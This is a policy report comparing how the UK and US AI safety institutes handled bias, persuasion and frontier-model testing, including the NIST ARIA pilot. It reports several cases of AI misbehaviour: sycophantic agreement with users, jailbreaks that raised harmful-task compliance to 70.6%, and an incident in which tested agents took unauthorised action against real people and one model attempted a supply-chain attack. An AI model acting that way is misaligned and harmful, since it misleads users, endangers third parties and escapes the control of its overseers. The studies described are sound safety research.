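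In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had most of their 2,302 participants spend 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. This suggests that people act on, or at least report acting on, much of a chatbot's advice. Among those who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

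A filter checked every reply before the participant saw it. A later review found that 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one of them. After two to three weeks, wellbeing was no higher among people who had discussed a problem than among people who had talked about hobbies.

AISI's study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is more technical and involved no human participants. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. One was whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into ten statements, half affirming the same claim and half denying it. Some were plain assertions, and others expressed a belief or a firm conviction, held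 by either "I" or "the user".

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded each answer from 0 to 15 on signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose as the user sounded more certain. Statements in the first person also produced more sycophancy than statements about "the user".

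Dubois and colleagues then had a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. The method worked best when a separate model did the rewriting.

Part of the gap between questions and statements is built into the comparison, because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The graders also disagreed a lot about how sycophantic the answers were, although Dubois and colleagues allowed for that in their analysis. The remedy is still useful, since a developer can add it with one line of instructions and a user can apply it for free. AISI acknowledged in its April 2026 post *Ask Don't Tell* that it had tested only single exchanges with artificial prompts, on subjects without a clear right answer.

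In June 2026 the team released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks. It covers five languages in text and speech, according to AISI's *Blog*.

The human trials take months, and developers replace their models faster than that. Tests of hacking or chemistry largely avoid this problem. The version of GPT-4o in the advice trial was 18 months old when Luettgau and colleagues posted their results. Findings about people probably stay valid longer than findings about models, but AISI can hardly run a four-week trial on a model it receives shortly before release.

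### Societal resilience

In its work on societal resilience, AISI planned to track how organisations and individuals use AI and to look for risks that emerge as its use spreads, such as over-reliance on AI, critical infrastructure that depends on it, labour market disruption, and agents whose interactions destabilise markets. The societal resilience team focuses on the sectors that most affect people's lives, especially where people cannot control or consent to the AI they encounter. Discrimination would fit this focus, but AISI does not include it among its examples.

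Much of AISI's published work on the subject is about how people use AI. In its survey for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. (The executive summary gives the figure as "over a third", which is slightly too high.) About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only about 5% used products designed for companionship.

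These 2,028 people were the participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, and they answered the survey before the trial began. They were representative of the census population, but they had signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for a month, so they may have been keener on chatbots than other people of the same age, sex and background.

AISI also studied how a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, reacted to several outages. The community normally produced about 33 posts an hour, and during one outage the number rose more than thirtyfold. Any popular service attracts complaints when it breaks, so the surge alone proves little. The content of the posts is better evidence, since many described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some users said they were losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities. But people who post in such a forum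 are probably among the most attached users.

The third strand of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* was about AI agents in finance. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that give AI systems access to financial tools, and graded each by how much freedom it gives the AI system. The lowest grade covers reading data from a trusted source, and the higher grades cover moving money or acting without restriction. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly listed connectors let agents carry out transactions. The listings don't show how often anyone uses a connector or whether its publisher has described it accurately.

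In 2026 AISI applied this kind of monitoring to 177,000 agent tools across the economy. It also worked with the government's new Future of Work Unit on a pilot study of how much AI improves workers' productivity on common tasks. In its December 2025 report, AISI had distinguished the societal impacts it could study well, which are closely tied to AI capabilities, from "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The productivity pilot, two months later, suggests that AISI still intended to do some economic research itself.

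### The 2023 list, item by item

The founding paper's section on societal impacts listed six kinds of harm. The table compares that list with what AISI has planned or published since it was renamed.

| Harm in the 2023 list | Status | Work since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological effects | Kept | Trials of relationship-seeking AI and personal advice; survey of emotional use; study of sycophancy |
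| Privacy harms | Recast | Plans to test whether AI can manipulate people into revealing personal information; an international exercise on agents that leak sensitive data |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Kept | Political persuasion experiments; a game that tests how well AI deceives people; RealityTest |
| Biased outputs and reasoning | Dropped | None in the agenda or the institute's posts |
| Damage to democracy and trust in institutions | Kept | Study of voters' use of chatbots; political persuasion experiments |
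| Systemic discrimination | Dropped | None in the agenda or the institute's posts |

AISI has expanded its work on psychological effects and persuasion well beyond what it published in 2024. It still studies democracy, but mainly elections and political knowledge, with less on trust in institutions. Privacy is the earlier topic it has least clearly continued to study. Its work now covers personal information that a chatbot might get someone to reveal or an agent might leak, but not most of what a bank or a government department does with personal data. Kirk and colleagues found that participants were quite comfortable telling a chatbot about themselves, with an average of 68 on a 100-point scale, and that friendlier versions raised the figure slightly.

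Both of the items that AISI dropped concerned discrimination. The closest its agenda comes to the subject is the deception game, in which one player questions another to work out that person's gender. AISI hoped to learn whether some groups of people are easier for AI to deceive, but this would not show whether a system treats the groups unequally.

The renaming therefore did not remove societal harm from the institute's remit. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported only that the rebrand had removed the focus on "areas such as bias, copyright and freedom of speech". This was right about bias, but the 2023 list had not included copyright or freedom of speech. The jobs described in the article, including a lead for criminal misuse, also involved work on present harms.

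AISI's criteria for choosing risks don't explain why it kept studying emotional reliance but dropped discrimination. Loneliness and attachment to chatbots don't threaten national security any more obviously than a biased benefits system does, and discrimination can be severe and widespread. AISI also kept studying harms that don't depend on frontier models. Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the frontier systems of the time, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that small models can be made very persuasive.

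AISI could reasonably reply that governments know much less about conversations with chatbots than about discrimination by algorithms. That is a good defence for recruitment software and credit scoring, but a weaker one for chatbots that give career advice, which were just as new when AISI tested them for bias in 2024.

The 2025 advice trial came close to the same subject. Luettgau and colleagues let participants discuss their careers, and in half of the advice conditions they gave the model the participant's demographic details. Their three research questions were about the content and safety of the advice, why people follow it and what it does to their wellbeing, not whether men and women, or richer and poorer people, received different advice. The transcripts could perhaps have answered that question with little extra work, although real people's problems differ too much for a comparison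 as clean as the one made with invented teenagers in 2024. Kyle's letter, which excluded bias by name, explains the omission better than any of the scientific criteria, though nothing in the paper shows that the researchers considered the question and rejected it.

### The institute in late 2026

AISI is now large compared with the other institutes in the group. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 30 in May 2024. The page still names Adam Beaumont as interim director, although de Zoete and Burnikell now direct the institute. The seven research areas that AISI gives as examples include human influence and societal resilience but not criminal misuse. AISI files the fraud study under societal resilience, so it may have merged some of its criminal misuse work into that team.

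AISI's grants have prioritised research on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) over research on societal risks. In April 2025 AISI announced 20 awards from the societal risks programme it had opened before the renaming. Each was worth at most £200,000, so the total was no more than £4 million. By February 2026 a separate fund for alignment had reached £27 million with the help of outside partners, and 60 projects had been chosen.

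AISI's recent publications also lean towards security. It published 41 posts between January and 26 October 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 18 that followed RealityTest in June reports research on human influence or societal resilience. Most are about cyberattacks, misbehaving agents, biological models or the institute's own testing methods. More research on human influence and societal resilience may appear later, because human trials take a long time and AISI agreed in May to work with Microsoft on subjects including societal resilience.

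AISI spent part of that period dealing with an accident in its own testing. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. In October, it described new security measures and published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (breaking into a target through software the target relies on). The incident gave AISI a strong reason to put more people on agents and security, regardless of what ministers wanted.

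In its posts up to 26 October, AISI did not announce a new remit from ministers or a return to work on bias. Kyle's exclusion of bias therefore still seems to be the policy, although AISI may not have posted about every instruction from a minister.

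## What did the US mean in 2023 by covering the full spectrum of AI risk?

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. She said that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to all of humanity to harm done to one person. The Biden administration divided responsibility for these risks among many agencies. The institute, which had about a dozen staff a year later, mostly worked on the most advanced models.

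### The argument in London

Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with the dangers that most concerned the summit. She warned that AI might enable cyberattacks on a new scale or help someone make biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. She said these threats were often called existential because they could end humanity, and she agreed that they demanded global action.

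Other threats, she went on, were already causing harm, and to many people these "also feel existential". She gave four examples:

- An older man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- A young father goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world can't tell fact from fiction amid a flood of AI-enabled falsehoods.

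Each time, she asked whether this was not also existential for the man, the woman, the father's family or democracy. She concluded that the definition of AI safety had to include threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people, as well as to humanity.

The argument uses "existential" both for a bioweapon that could end the human species and for a wrongful conviction that ruins one person's life. Harris did not need the two to be equally bad, because a definition of safety can include lesser harms. But her definition gave no way to rank the harms, and an institute with few staff would have to rank them. Only the facial recognition example is explicitly about discriminatory bias.

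Harris aimed her speech partly at the summit. *VP Supplemental Pool visit to London #2* (2023), a White House official's briefing note, lists urging other countries to address the full spectrum, including bias and discrimination, as one of the speech's goals. In the Bletchley declaration, as Araujo and colleagues quote it, governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation that frontier systems might amplify. The US also signed the declaration, so Harris was adding to the summit's agenda, not rejecting it. Rishi Sunak had promised similar breadth the week before, but Harris's emphasis was different, as she dealt with catastrophe briefly and built her argument on everyday harms.

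### One order for many agencies

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the speech. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers discrimination, biological weapons, AI-generated images, privacy and workers' rights. The first of its eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth is that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights. Biden assigned responsibility for these two subjects mostly to different officials.

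Biden assigned civil rights work mainly to the departments that already enforced or administered the relevant laws. He told the Attorney General to coordinate action against discrimination involving AI and to report within a year on AI in criminal justice. The Department of Labor was to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department was to write guidance on software that screens tenants. The health and agriculture departments were to address automated decisions about public benefits, including appeals to a human. Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act.

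The order gave the work on dangerous capabilities largely to the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. Commerce had to require developers of such models to report their training plans, security measures and test results. At first, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. In July 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that most models on the market had been trained with up to about 10^25 operations.

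The order's reporting rule treated the two kinds of harm unevenly. Biden defined red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, the order required developers to report only results concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication, so a developer that found its model discriminated against women did not have to report it.

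NIST's own tasks had the same emphasis. Within 270 days it had to write red-teaming guidelines, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, to generative AI. It also had to write guidelines on a privacy technique and help industry screen orders for synthetic DNA. The White House budget office would set minimum practices for the government's own use of AI, including checks for algorithmic discrimination. NIST's most explicit duty on discrimination was to develop tools to help agencies follow those practices.

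The table follows Harris's four examples through the order to the institute's first publications and plans.

| Harris's example | Response in the order | Who led it | The institute's part by July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost health plan | Strategy for AI in healthcare, including benefits administration | Health department | Nothing specific |
| Deepfake threats | Report on ways to stop AI producing intimate images of real people without consent | Commerce | Draft guidance on misuse; further guidance on synthetic content planned |
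| Wrongful imprisonment | Report on AI in criminal justice, including police surveillance and forensic analysis | Attorney General | Guidance on algorithmic discrimination promised in 2023 |
| Fact and fiction | Report and guidance on labelling and detecting AI-generated content | Commerce | Further guidance on synthetic content planned |

The institute worked on the two examples that involve generated images and text. Other departments led the work on the remaining two, which involve software that helps make decisions about people.

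### What reached the institute's own goals

The institute's remit included discrimination from the start. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would develop ways to evaluate and mitigate dangerous capabilities, and would run tests itself. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as watermarking, privacy and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The institute was therefore meant to help other agencies act against discrimination, but nobody had specifically told it to test models for discrimination.

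Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released the institute's strategic vision in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, demonstrating and spreading its practices, and supporting institutions and coordination around it. All three could apply to a biased hiring tool as easily as to a model that helps hackers. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), describes the safety institute as working across a spectrum of risks to national security, public safety and "individual rights". Discrimination fits under the last of these. But none of the three goals commits the safety institute to work on discrimination, and the problems it proposed to solve included a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI.

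Kelly was much more specific two months later. She had been a driving force behind the executive order while at the White House. In an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which CSIS published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said that existing regulators already had powers over AI used in lending or employment decisions. She said her institute was focused on "the underlying frontier models", which were new and changing fast. Kelly took the full spectrum to be the government's job, with her institute responsible for the frontier. The interview is less formal than the strategy but explains the choice better.

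The first publications fit her description. In July the institute released draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 practices. Kelly said it was about cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and harm from synthetic content. She also listed NIST's final guidance on secure software, its plan for international standards and the generative AI companion to its risk framework. None of these documents was devoted to discrimination.

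### The consortium

The institute's consortium of outside organisations came closer to covering Harris's full spectrum. Its founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), sought members with expertise in fields including AI fairness, sociotechnical methods, red-teaming and economics. Bias is not among the nine tasks the notice then lists. The closest is the eighth, to explore how society and technology interact, including how people make sense of AI in different contexts.

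More than 200 organisations had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium by February 2024. NIST's member list (2024) includes the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Latino civil-rights group UnidosUS, Queer in AI and the civil-rights technology centre of the Leadership Conference Education Fund. It also includes METR, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, which work on frontier risk, and the largest model developers.

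Some of the other members could have shown the institute AI in everyday use, which model developers could not. They included Bank of America, Wells Fargo, the health provider Kaiser Permanente, and two companies that sell hiring software, Workday and Eightfold AI. The institute therefore had suitable partners for studying bias in lending or recruitment. But NIST accepted various combinations of expertise, products, data and models as contributions, so a bank could probably join without sharing its lending records.

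At the launch, NIST said the consortium would contribute to guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and watermarking. By July it had 280 members and had just set up task forces. Those Kelly named covered biosecurity, safeguards, and the use of NIST's risk framework. The last could include fairness, but although civil-rights groups had won a place in the consortium, none of the task forces she named was their own.

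### Ten million dollars and a dozen staff

Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, four senators, two from each party, welcomed this as initial funding and said it would pay for experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, a joint research centre and support for the consortium.

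*NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) shows that the institute's funding of up to $10 million came out of NIST's existing research programmes, whose budget had just fallen from $890 million to $857 million. The institute's share was about 1.2%. Members of Congress had meanwhile reserved $303 million of NIST's budget, 30 times the institute's maximum, for projects in their districts, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024).

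NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May 2024 that the cuts had also forced the agency to freeze hiring and cut back some programmes, as Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff at the US institute that October, while the UK institute already had just over 30 technical researchers by May. Kelly's interviewer, Gregory Allen, put the British budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, though the original £100 million had to last until 2030.

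A dozen people could not test health insurers, police forces, landlords and frontier models, but they could have run an experiment as simple as the UK institute's on career advice. The budget therefore explains why the US institute did not cover the whole spectrum, but not why it chose frontier models. The order's deadlines and the kinds of expert the senators expected it to hire better explain that choice.

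### Too narrow or too broad?

Some analysts thought such institutes were too specialised and might neglect fairness and bias. Araujo and colleagues, like Kelly, give the usual reply that sector agencies are better placed to deal with AI's effects in the sectors they know, while a dedicated body is useful for advanced models because they change so quickly. This is a good answer for a tenant-screening program but a weaker one for a general-purpose model that gives poorer children worse career advice. Companies may build many products on that model, and each regulator would meet the problem one product at a time, whereas the institute could test the model itself.

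Other critics thought NIST was taking on too much. Frank Lucas, the Republican who chaired the House committee, praised its AI work but feared that new duties would take attention from its core programmes. In Taylor's account, he did not single out civil rights. The previous month, more than 80 organisations had asked Congress to fund NIST's full AI request for 2025, an increase of $47.7 million, part of it for the institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) organised their letter with the Center for AI Safety, the consumer group Public Knowledge and others. Two years later the institute was still getting up to $10 million.

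Analysts also worried that a safety institute would neglect innovation and competitiveness. Harris had called the choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation a false one, and Kelly argued that safety creates trust, which leads people to adopt AI. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Lucas's objection, because a small agency can have too few staff to do all of its worthwhile work.

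Leaving discrimination to other agencies also meant relying on them to keep working on it. Their enforcement powers came from older laws, but their new AI deadlines and assignments came from the same executive order as NIST's. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025.

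## How did NIST test everyday harms alongside frontier models?

While the US institute was testing AI models in 2024, another group at NIST ran a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which studied what happens when ordinary people use AI. That autumn, members of the public tried to trick a meal-planning chatbot into suggesting food that its user could not eat. At about the same time, the US and UK institutes tested whether an unreleased Anthropic model could hack into computers or interpret DNA sequences. The ARIA group came closer than the US institute to studying discrimination, but neither measured it.

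### One framework and twelve risks

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before the institute existed. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern (assigning responsibility for risk), map (working out who will use a system and what could go wrong), measure (testing and tracking the risks), and manage (deciding which risks to reduce and how).

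The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST set no pass marks, so each organisation decides how much risk to accept. In 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to edit the framework.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The profile lists twelve risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; loss of privacy; environmental damage; harmful bias and homogenisation (outputs that are too alike); poor arrangements between people and AI, such as people trusting it too much; damage to information integrity; weaker information security; intellectual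 property infringement; obscene or abusive content; and faults in components from outside suppliers.

NIST lists the risks alphabetically by heading, so weapons and bias have the same standing. This is closer to Harris's full spectrum of risks than the institute's early work was. But NIST used very different methods to measure the different risks.

### How ARIA worked

NIST launched ARIA's pilot on 28 May 2024. The programme was meant to apply the framework's "measure" function and help people determine whether a technology would be valid, reliable, safe, secure, private and fair in use, according to SoS-VO's *NIST Launches ARIA, a New Program to Advance Sociotechnical Testing and Evaluation*. It was a research programme, and its lead told AFCEA, a defence-technology association, that NIST had not designed it for oversight or certification. A company could therefore submit a chatbot without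 risking a penalty.

Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot report of November 2025, explain. The testers used them in three scenarios:

- **TV Spoilers:** the chatbot discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
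- **Meal Planner:** the chatbot suggests meals that respect the user's diet and preferences. This stood in for the risks of personalisation, "such as harmful bias".
- **Pathfinder:** the chatbot helps plan a trip without inventing facts. This stood in for confident false statements in general.

Harmless stand-ins for secrets, such as the ending of a sitcom, let the public try to extract protected information from a chatbot without anyone handling a real secret. But the results may not carry over to dangerous information. A developer will probably train a model much more heavily to protect information about weapons than TV plots, so a chatbot that gives away plots might still refuse to help a terrorist.

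NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, evaluators followed a fixed script. In one example that NIST (2025) published with the pilot results, the evaluator requests hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then adapts the request for a vegetarian, a $50 budget, a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease.

In red-teaming, people attacked the chatbots. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran the exercise in September and October 2024 and opened it to any adult living in the US. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Rumman Chowdhury, who had not continued in her post at the UK institute, was one of the organisers. Participants could make a chatbot break a rule by getting it either to release forbidden information or to withhold permitted information, so a chatbot that refused every request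 would have failed.

In field testing, people used the chatbots for their own purposes. Someone with a dietary restriction would plan a meal with the chatbot, exchanging as many messages as needed, and then fill in a questionnaire. NIST asked whether the advice was helpful, accurate and complete, whether the user trusted the application, and how likely the user was to cook the meal.

Seven annotators then examined 508 conversations from the pilot. They judged, among other things, whether the chatbot had broken a rule, whether its information was current and whether it had padded its answers.

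### From conversations to a score

NIST combined the evidence in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a score from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe the calculation, which works upwards from individual answers:

1. Convert every annotation and questionnaire answer to the 0–10 scale.
2. Combine the answers to each question across conversations.
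3. Combine the questions into one score for annotators and another for users, generally by taking the mean. For field testers' questionnaires, use the median.
4. Average the annotator and user scores to get a score for each level of testing. Model testing has no user score, because an engineer runs the script.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

The last step is:

overall risk = max(model testing, red-teaming, field testing)

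The application that NIST scored on the Meal Planner received model-testing scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95 from annotators, an average of 6.30. It scored 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing, and its overall score was 6.30, the highest of the three. The applications scored on TV Spoilers and Pathfinder received 4.29 and 2.88. These scores can't be used to rank the applications, because each did a different task and the scores come without margins of error.

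Taking the maximum is cautious because an application that fails badly in one setting cannot offset that with better results in another. But it also means that a few scripted conversations can determine the result, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the Meal Planner's high scores came from small samples. A simple average of the three levels would have been about 4.2.

The people who planned meals with the application were much happier with it than the annotators who read its answers to scripted prompts were. The users' questionnaires produced a risk score of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed mistakes, that the model may have handled automated prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. If users did miss mistakes, their satisfaction is poor evidence of safety, particularly for someone with an allergy.

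Across the three examples, Greenberg and colleagues found more favourable judgements than unfavourable ones. The recurring problems were unnatural dialogue, unnecessary material and broken rules. In the set of judgements that NIST calibrated, annotators found a broken rule in 49 of 267 cases (about 18%). This rate does not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter a broken rule, because many of the testers were trying to cause one.

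The pilot contributed little on discriminatory bias. NIST had planned to score ten dimensions, including the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, according to Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. It scored only validity and reliability. No questionnaire included a question about unfair treatment, and the Meal Planner was a weak substitute for a test of discrimination. It could show that the chatbot had failed an allergic user by suggesting a recipe with nuts, but to find discrimination, NIST would have had to compare how often the chatbot failed different groups.

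The samples were too small for a reliable comparison of failure rates between groups. At the launch, the consulting firm ML Strategies reported that NIST had spoken of field tests with hundreds or thousands of people, but the published scores rely on questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. With about ten field testers in each of two groups, one bad recipe would change a group's failure rate by about ten percentage points.

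### The joint tests of late 2024

In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it examine major new models before and after release. It ran its first two published pre-deployment tests with the UK institute, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

The two institutes ran separate tests and compared their findings. In many of these tests, the evaluators set up the model as an agent, with a goal and a set of software tools. The model proposed a command, and the testing software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

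The tests of Sonnet covered four domains, as US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report:

- **Biology:** the US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on every category except reading tables in papers. With software tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.
- **Cyberattacks:** Sonnet solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking challenges that the US institute set, slightly less than the best comparison model's 35%.
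- **Software and AI development:** on tasks that involved improving another AI model, Sonnet achieved an average of 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model.
- **Safeguards:** evaluators sent harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

The safeguard results were the most troubling. When the US institute made harmful requests without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers received the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of the four jailbreaks it tried, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5. The UK institute raised Sonnet's score on harmful agent tasks from 5.8% to 70.6% with a simple template.

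For o1, the institutes tested the same domains apart from safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved 45% of the 40 hacking challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best other model. On the UK institute's easier challenges, o1 scored 79% and another model scored 90%. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools, which may explain some of the difference. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read transcripts of the US hacking tests.

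Neither report included discrimination as a test domain. The US institute tested Sonnet with harmful requests from a public collection, but used only those about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. Tests of this kind would have revealed little about discrimination anyway, because they can show that a model agrees to write something abusive but not that it gives a woman worse advice than a man.

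NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* acknowledged that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and differs between the US and the UK. Three months later, Kyle gave a similar reason for keeping the UK institute away from bias. Both institutes had nevertheless tested harmful requests despite disagreement about what counts as one.

### A meal-planning chatbot under both methods

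Suppose a supermarket offers a meal-planning chatbot built on a new frontier model. ARIA's testers would study the chatbot as customers use it. They would run scripted prompts about allergies, invite people to trick the chatbot into adding nuts, and watch shoppers with real dietary needs plan a dinner. They might find that the chatbot correctly identifies foods that contain gluten but stops accounting for the user's coeliac disease after several messages.

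The institutes would mostly test the underlying model rather than the supermarket's chatbot. They might test whether the model could help someone produce a toxin, and whether a jailbreak would make it give advice on poisoning food. Even if the model did very well, the customer with coeliac disease would not be protected, because nobody would have tested whether the chatbot remembers a diet. ARIA's field testers would be very unlikely to ask about toxins.

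Neither method, as NIST used it in 2024, would reliably reveal whether the chatbot planned halal meals less reliably than vegetarian ones, or suggested less nutritious food to customers who seemed poor. ARIA could have detected these differences with more people and a comparison between groups. The institutes could have done so more cheaply with thousands of paired prompts that differed only in the customer's religion or income, much as the UK institute had varied the parents' jobs in its career-advice experiment.

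| | ARIA pilot | Joint model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | An application and the people using it | A model, often working as an agent with software tools |
| Time | Red-teaming in September and October 2024; report in November 2025 | A limited period before release; reports within weeks |
| Main costs | Recruiting and protecting testers, annotating conversations | Specialist staff, computing and the design of tasks |
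| Access | Applications that organisations volunteered | Unreleased models, through agreements with developers |
| Openness | Prompts, instructions and scores published; scored applications not named | Models named and many scores published; some attacks, tasks and biology results withheld |

The difference in time is partly due to the methods. People need instructions, protection and time to answer questions, while an evaluator can run the same hacking challenges on each new model. Running the models also cost US AISI and UK AISI much less than paying people to do the tasks would have. But during the 13 months between ARIA's red-teaming and its report, the government changed and ARIA's lead left, which may also have contributed to the delay.

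ARIA's secrecy let participants learn about their products without public embarrassment. The institutes withheld material that might help an attacker, and the UK institute did not publish any of its biology findings on Sonnet. Both practices are defensible, but ARIA's meant that consumers could not find out which meal planner had scored 6.30.

### Did the two groups work together?

NIST's *AI Evaluations* explains that NIST planned to release data from ARIA's pilot to outside researchers, partly to "inform other AI safety evaluation efforts". But the published reports contain little sign that the institute and ARIA used each other's work. The Sonnet report has 17 references, and none is to an ARIA document or the Risk Management Framework, although ARIA's draft plan had been available for five months. ARIA's pilot report doesn't cite the institute's tests among its seven references.

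The institute's links with its UK counterpart are much better documented. It used jailbreaks that the UK institute had developed, and the two discussed each other's methods and results. The joint reports do not name the staff who ran the tests, so some people may have worked on both efforts. There may also have been informal conversations that were not recorded in print.

The two groups could have used each other's resources. US AISI and UK AISI wrote in the Sonnet report that red-teaming by larger groups and monitoring after release might provide more reliable evidence about safeguards than pre-deployment tests alone. Humane Intelligence had just organised 457 volunteers for another part of NIST, the agency that housed US AISI.

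Humane Intelligence then ran an in-person event at a cybersecurity conference in late October, for which it chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in that exercise. The red-teamers attacked office software and models from four owners, and judged how useful the generative AI profile was as a guide for red-teaming. Kennedy and colleagues say a US government partner helped organise the event but do not name the partner, which could have been the institute, another part of NIST or a different agency.

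### ARIA and its former staff

Reva Schwartz, who had led ARIA, and Gabriella Waters, a NIST associate on the team, were at the company Civitaas Insights by May 2025. With Chowdhury and others who had worked on ARIA, they argued for a much larger version of its approach. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output from the longer-term effects of using it. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can show whether a chatbot answers correctly, but not whether employees come to rely on it too much or whether it changes their work.

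As a remedy, they propose field tests that run for days or weeks, with random assignment and hundreds or thousands of people. They acknowledge that many researchers consider this work slow and expensive, and that no infrastructure for it exists. They also accept that feedback from thousands of users does not automatically reveal effects on democracy or the economy. The same limit applies to discrimination, because a biased system can harm people who never use it, such as job applicants whose CVs it ranks.

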